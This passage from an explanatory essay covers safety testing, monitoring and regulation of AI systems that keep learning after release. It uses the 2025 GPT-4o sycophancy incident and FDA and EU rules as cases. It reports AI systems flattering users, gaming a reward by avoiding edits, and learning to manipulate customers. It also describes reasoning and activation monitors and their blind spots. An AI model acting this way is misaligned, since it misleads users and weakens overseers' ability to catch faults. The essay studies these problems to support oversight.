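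A *release gate* is a set of tests that an updated model must pass before it reaches users. *RADE* recommends two kinds of test: a permanent set, to show whether anything has become worse, and a fresh set from changed conditions. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that developers should test the complete system, including its memory and tools, and not rely on the scores they used to select the update. However, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on agents that learn after release, points out that testers can't easily fake the memory an agent builds up over months of real work, because it contains chains of connected events.

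A gate also needs to check the result on each measure separately. If a model gets 20 points worse on one of ten measures and stays the same on the rest, its average falls by only two points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tested two small models for traits such as self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, and found a change that a single overall score would have missed.

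Frequent releases give even a good gate many chances to fail. As an invented example, suppose a company releases a version every five hours, or about 1,750 a year. If 2% of versions carry a serious fault and the gate catches 95% of those, the number that get through each year is

$$1{,}750 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 = 1.75$$

So on average, nearly two seriously faulty versions reach users each year. If the faults occur independently, the chance of at least one in a given year is 83%.

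Monthly releases wouldn't necessarily be safer. Each monthly version would combine about 146 of the small updates, and if it also combined their faults, it would contain three faults on average. The gate would then miss as many faults a year as before. If instead only 2% of monthly versions were faulty, a faulty one would get through about every 80 years. Releasing less often helps if the company uses the extra time to test more thoroughly.

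The company also has to check that its gate catches 95% of faults. It could plant 100 known faults and count how many the gate catches. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* takes a similar approach, deliberately changing models by known amounts. If the gate caught 95 of the 100, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%, which means between one and four faulty versions would get through each year. This range applies only to the kinds of fault the company planted, so a gate with no test for flattery could still let every flattering version through.

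### Staged release with a comparison group

In a *staged release*, a small share of users get the new version first while a comparison group keeps the old one. This can reveal faults that no tester thought of, because real users bring problems that the test sets lack. Staged releases work poorly for detecting rare harms. If a fault seriously hurts one user in 10,000, a trial with 10,000 users would produce one case on average, too few to distinguish from chance.

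Comparing each update only with the previous version can miss harm that builds up slowly. Suppose 5% of users abandon a task in frustration, and each of ten updates raises that share by 0.1 percentage points. Reliably detecting one of these increases would take about 770,000 users in each group, while detecting the total rise to 6% would take only about 8,300. A company that releases often should therefore keep some users on a much older version for a while, although those users have to wait for improvements.

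*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea to study personal assistants that rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools, comparing each learning assistant with a frozen copy. The learning assistants completed 47.2% of later tasks, compared with 35.7% for the frozen copies. However, they also failed 43.9% of the safety tests, while the frozen copies failed none.

That contrast is larger than a user would typically see, because Das and colleagues searched for tests that only the learning assistant failed. Across all the tests they tried during the search, the failure rates were 32.2% for learning assistants and 24.3% for the others. Even this gap may be larger than the typical one, since the search kept revising tasks to make learning assistants fail.

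### Monitoring what the objective leaves out

Jackson and colleagues monitored a metric that Composer's reward did nothing to maintain, and so discovered that it was avoiding edits. This kind of monitoring continues after release, so it can detect changes that emerge over time, but only in things that people measure.

Someone also has to decide how large a change should raise an alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as detecting a shift quickly without too many false alarms. Suppose a company records one figure a day. The figure normally follows a bell curve around its average, and a fault raises that average by two standard deviations.

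| Alarm goes off at | False alarms | Average time to detect the fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 standard deviations above normal | One every 44 days | 2 days |
| 3 standard deviations above normal | One every two years | 6 days |

A system that gets a new version every five hours goes through about 30 versions in six days. Methods that add up small deviations over time can detect weaker faults sooner. But a monitor that keeps redefining "normal" from recent data may treat a slow decline as normal.

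Software can also monitor a model's internal activity. The Initiative suggests checking whether the mechanisms behind refusals survive each update, which might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changes. These monitors can go out of date. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested four monitors on two models. They mostly kept working after *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save computing power, but further training often made them less accurate, so a developer would have to retest the monitor along with the model.

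### Logs, pauses and rollback

A log of updates helps engineers find out which data or reward caused a problem, but it doesn't prevent harm. Pausing the updates stops a fault from getting worse while leaving the current version in use. A *rollback* replaces that version with an earlier one. It requires an earlier version that was good, and it doesn't reverse what the faulty version has already done. For example, if an assistant has saved misleading notes, they will remain after engineers restore its old parameters.

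Oversight is easier when a system learns through readable memory, because engineers can correct a single entry, which they can't do in a model's parameters. They can also remove one note and run the test again, or filter what the system stores as well as what it sees. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026), on language models that learn from what users tell them, recommends that models look up facts in documents when those facts change often, need a traceable source or may have to be removed. In its experiments, writing new facts into the parameters lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points on facts that the updates weren't meant to affect.

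Readable notes can still be hard to judge. The notes that weakened the coding agent's refusals came from ordinary programming, so a reviewer who looked only for harmful requests might have approved them all.

Learned tools are even harder to check. In one case from *SEABench*, an assistant wrote a tool that hid private details only when asked, though it should have hidden them by default. Das and colleagues also built a monitor that checked the assistant's reasoning for signs of danger. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures from learned instructions or memory, but only 55% of those from tools, because the reasoning could look harmless while the fault was in the tool's code.

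### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI had several of these safeguards when it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that told users what they wanted to hear. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

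OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted mix of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

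Two changes that are harmless separately can together make a system favor flattery over honesty. In an invented example, the main reward gives an honest answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' approval gives them 0.5 and 0.8. Approval starts with a weight of zero, and each change adds 0.4 to it. A test of either change alone would show the honest answer ahead by 0.80 to 0.72. With both changes, the flattering answer leads by 1.04 to 1.00.

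OpenAI then reviewed the update. The standard test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good results and released the update because users had liked it. It later called this "the wrong call".

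The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's written instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. In Wiener's terms, OpenAI took about two days to notice the problem and about two more to act on it.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The fuller account promised further changes:

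- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even when A/B results look good.
- Release tests include sycophancy, and hands-on testing counts for more.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and describes their known limitations.

The tests failed here because they left out the trait that mattered, not because their results had expired. OpenAI had tested the version that users received, and the results were only days old. The A/B test couldn't make up for the omission, because it relied partly on user approval, which had also helped to train the model.

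*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees and adds details that make OpenAI look worse. In the A/B test, users of the new version had been more likely to come back every day. OpenAI said that testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees said that before the release, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. The rollback was only a partial remedy, because it restored a late-March version that was better at mathematics and coding but that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also described as too sycophantic.

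### What changed afterwards

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5 validated users less, and that outside psychiatrists found it better at recognising mental health problems but still poor at noticing harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o at the same time, restored it after some users protested, and announced in January 2026 that it would permanently remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then, 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o each day.

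It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's release process improved. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff of intense competition, and a linked memo included a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Usage was therefore still a target, but that doesn't show that it overrode the new checks. The goblins appeared in GPT-5.1, released the following month. They were far less serious than encouraging someone's delusions, but they were another personality change that the tests missed.

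Outsiders can't easily check what OpenAI did to GPT-4o either. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), the latest fixed, dated copy OpenAI has provided is from November 2024, so researchers can't compare the flattering version with the one that replaced it.

A release gate that includes a sycophancy test can still miss problems. Most such tests use a single exchange, but *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models became more sycophantic when working as agents. A model can also pass by becoming stubborn. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared how often models adopted a position when a user endorsed it and when a reliable source did. Models that deferred less to users also tended to defer less to reliable sources, so a release gate should test how a model responds to each.

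### Can values change after release?

A system's aims could also change after people test it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes three ways this could happen, some with much more evidence than others.

The best-supported concern is that an agent learns from tasks nobody selected with its values in mind. Developers can remove training tasks that reward dishonesty before release, but afterwards the tasks come from customers, and an agent that learns from successful sales may learn to manipulate buyers. Shao and colleagues gave leading models memories of past successes in 40 constructed cases from sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, the models repeated what had earned good feedback, even though it now went against the interests of the user or the company. One service agent offered refunds that nobody had requested. Shao and colleagues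 also found that language models that trained themselves on coding tasks gradually became less safe. These experiments show that an agent's behaviour can change, but such changes don't necessarily mean that it has acquired a new goal.

A second possibility is *value systematisation*, in which an agent reflects on its goals and replaces several of them with one simpler principle. An agent that should be helpful, harmless and honest will sometimes find that these goals conflict. It might decide that one always comes first and, if it has memory, save that conclusion for later conversations. The argument relies mostly on an analogy with human philosophers, some of whom move from ordinary moral intuitions to a single theory such as utilitarianism. The essay acknowledges that other researchers disagree about what would trigger the process.

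Values might also spread from one copy of a system to another through shared memory. Some chatbot personas have persuaded users to post prompts that recreate the same persona elsewhere, but people had to do the copying. Coding agents on the same project can share a file of instructions, so values could spread between them more directly. The essay gives no example of a harmful goal spreading through such a file.

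Readable updates with a fixed limit would make all three kinds of change easier to notice. According to the essay, companies are somewhat unlikely to release agents with unlimited, unreadable updates to the public, but they may use such agents internally for difficult research. Tests before public release would come too late for internal use, so a company would have to start monitoring when its own staff start working with the agent.

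## Law: rules for products that keep learning

OpenAI didn't need a regulator's permission to release the flattering version of GPT-4o, but medical device makers usually need permission to sell a device, and it covers only the version the regulator examined. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same during use. A maker who wants to change it significantly generally has to apply again, which could mean twelve applications a year for a model that retrains every month.

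*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes the same mismatch in Europe, where regulators also designed approval for "a frozen artifact". The United States and the European Union both work around it by letting a maker describe certain changes in advance, so that the first approval covers them too.

### The American plan

Congress changed US medical device law in December 2022 to allow a *predetermined change control plan*. The maker submits the plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later carry out the planned changes without applying again. FDA officials explained in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that plans are optional.

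*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024) gives the details. FDA's 2025 reissue, the current version, recommends the same three parts.

The *description of modifications* lists the changes the maker plans. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific, testable changes, such as retraining on more patients or accepting images from another type of scanner. The maker also states how often updates will come, whether all customers will get the same updates, and whether software or a person will implement them. No planned change may alter the device's intended use.

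The *modification protocol* describes how the maker will produce and test each change. It covers the new data, the events that trigger retraining, the scores a new version has to reach and how the maker will tell users about it. Test data have to stay separate from training data. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the current version, which makes it harder for small losses to add up unnoticed. If a new version misses its target and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the change.

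The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together. GPT-4o is an example of why assessing the changes together matters, since each of its changes had looked beneficial separately.

The guidance isn't binding, but manufacturers must follow an authorised plan. Departing from it generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can have such devices seized or ask a court to stop their sale.

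One of the FDA's hypothetical examples shows the limits of such a plan. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the maker has a plan to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. If the retrained model does this without missing too many real emergencies, the maker can release it. But if the model can also predict instability before it begins, the maker can't advertise that ability without a new application, because the plan contains no method for testing such predictions.

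### A real update: Fibresolve

Fibresolve analyses chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a serious scarring of the lungs. Doctors use it alongside other evidence before resorting to invasive tests such as a biopsy. The FDA authorised it in 2024, together with a change plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe the first update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. Several of them work for IMVARIA, the company that makes Fibresolve.

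Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on version 1 if this information is missing. The plan required version 2 to meet the original targets of a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. Version 2 also had to be *non-inferior*, meaning the test had to rule out a loss of more than 10 percentage points. Both versions assessed the same 300 patients.

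| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with the disease whom it identified (sensitivity) | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients with other lung diseases whom it correctly ruled out (specificity) | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The 95% interval for the change in sensitivity ran from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 9.1, so version 2 easily passed the non-inferiority test. The evidence that it is better than version 1 is weak. The two versions disagreed on about 10 patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right about 8 of them and version 1 about 2. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time. A non-inferiority test is meant to keep out harmful updates, so an update that improves nothing can pass.

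Fibresolve also isn't a learning loop, because nothing in the update came from the device's use. People designed the new part and trained it on the same group of patients as version 1.

### How common are plans, and can a device update itself?

Plans are still unusual. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, 28 (16.7%) of the 168 machine learning devices that the agency authorised in 2024 had one. The software company IntuitionLabs gives a lower figure, 10.2% of new clearances by 2025. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues studied the years 2023 to 2025 and also found that most makers don't use plans, which they called a "missed opportunity".

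Software may in principle install updates without a person approving each one. The FDA calls this continuous learning, and its guidance says the agency "will consider" plans that include it, preferably with firm limits on what the updates can change. All the examples in the guidance are hypothetical, so they don't show whether any device already has this permission. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that most current AI devices use fixed algorithms, so any that learn continuously would be exceptions.

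### The European rules

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" means that the Act covers frozen models as well as learning ones. Its main duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include many medical devices and systems used in fields such as hiring and education. Before selling one, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For many medical devices, an independent organisation called a notified body takes part in the assessment.

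Three articles deal with what happens afterwards.

- Under Article 15, developers of high-risk systems that go on learning have to remove or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The Act calls these feedback loops. They are one form of performativity.
- Article 43 requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. Changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the provider fixed them in advance and documented them for the first assessment.
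- Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description has to be. The term "substantial modification" also has no equivalent in the EU's separate law on medical devices, which has its own procedures for changes. A provider could therefore satisfy Article 43 and still have to clear an update under device law.

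None of the duties in these three articles applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The National Law Review lists medical devices in the second group.

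Regulators elsewhere may follow the American model. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for agencies that want to adopt change plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

### A hospital model that retrains every month

Suppose a company sells hospitals a model that diagnoses a lung disease from scans. Each month, the company retrains each hospital's copy on data from that hospital's recent patients.

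| | United States | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly update without advance approval | New application if the change is significant | New assessment if the modification is substantial |
| Monthly update described in advance | Allowed if it follows the authorised plan | Not a substantial modification under the AI Act, but device law also applies |
| Different versions for different hospitals | Allowed if the plan explains which local conditions justify them | No specific rule in Article 43 |
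| Feedback loops | Covered only through advice on data and testing | Explicit duty to reduce them |
| In force | Yes | From 2 August 2028 |

The American rules are more developed, and a company can use them today, but the European rules deal more directly with a danger that monthly retraining creates. If doctors see the model's answer before they write down their diagnosis, some of its mistakes will enter the records as correct diagnoses. If the model makes 100 mistakes that doctors would have caught on their own, and they defer to it in 30 of those cases, the next version will train on 30 wrong labels. A test that uses the same records will count those mistakes as correct answers, so the model can pass every month while repeating them. The company could avoid this by having doctors who haven't seen the model's answers diagnose the test patients. This is consistent with the FDA's advice on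 choosing a reliable standard for the correct diagnosis.

Small test sets are another problem. Suppose 40 patients with the disease enter a hospital's test set each month, and the company uses Fibresolve's margin of 10 points. If the new version and the original do equally well and agree on 95% of these patients, the test can rule out a loss of more than about 6 points. After a year of retraining, they might agree on only 80%. The test could then rule out only losses above about 12 points, so even an equally good version would often fail. The more often a model disagrees with the version that regulators examined, the more patients it takes to show that it's still as good.

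A model's score can change because the patients have changed, as well as because the model has been updated. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026), a study by FDA scientists, proposes measuring three things separately: how much an update improves results on current data, how much results shift because the data changed, and how much the model retains of what it had learned. Suppose the old model scores 80% on last month's patients and 85% on this month's, while the new model scores 86% on this month's. The score has risen by six points, but five come from the change in patients and only one from the update. If the new model scores 78% on last month's patients, it has also lost two points there. In the study's simulations, models learned and retained knowledge steadily when the population changed gradually, but had to trade learning against retention when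 it changed quickly.

US rules are less settled when a hospital builds the model itself. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he thinks these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.

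### Too strict or too loose?

Some critics worry most about delay. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could keep improvements from patients. Plans reduce this problem only for changes that someone foresaw. In the intensive care example, the new ability to predict instability would have to wait for a new application because nobody had expected it.

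Other critics think the rules require too little evidence once a device is on sale. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) argues that current guidance lacks a method for quantifying safety over time, and proposes continuous limits on measures such as calibration and regret. Devices well within the limits would need less frequent review. A limit on regret would be hard to enforce, because a live system can't calculate its own regret. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates the FDA's review before sale as stronger than its monitoring afterwards, and predicts that the strain will fall mainly on that monitoring as devices become more adaptive.

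Whether delay or haste does more harm depends heavily on that monitoring. Suppose hospitals see 1,000 patients a month with a disease, and an update would catch 20 more of them. A six-month review would then lead to 120 missed diagnoses. Suppose also that 5% of updates contain a fault that misses 200 patients a month, and that a review would catch every such fault. If hospitals would notice the fault within a month, skipping the review would lead to an average of 10 missed diagnoses per update, far fewer than waiting. If they took a year to notice, the average would be 120, the same as waiting. Good monitoring after sale is therefore the best argument for quick updates, and a regulator that can't count on it has good reason to review them first.

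Neither set of rules gives much guidance on updates that another model selects. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA sets no standard for validating language models that act as judges. In August 2026, the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI in devices and asked for feedback on testing before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper raises the question of how to evaluate an automated supervisor, but doesn't specify what evidence should support a change that a judge picked. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes that makers document an independent clinical evaluation of each such change. This would prevent makers from releasing a model merely because it had learned to score well with its judge, but it would also bring back a slow human step.

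### Learning systems outside these rules

The FDA's plans are for medical devices, so they don't apply to Composer, Yandex's song recommender or Stalwart's spam filter. The EU's high-risk duties don't normally cover such products either, because entertainment and programming aren't among the listed fields. These duties depend on how a system is used, so they do cover a recommender that ranks job applicants.

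As a result, the duty to deal with feedback loops doesn't cover Composer, or the video and news feeds that provide some of the best evidence of such loops.

Other European rules partly cover these products. The AI Act bans some harmful forms of manipulation in any field, and it places separate duties on companies that make general-purpose models, including those behind many coding assistants. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks of their recommenders at least once a year, and before they introduce features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. None of these rules requires a regulator to approve an ordinary update. A recommender that gets new weights every ten minutes goes through more than 52,000 versions between yearly assessments.
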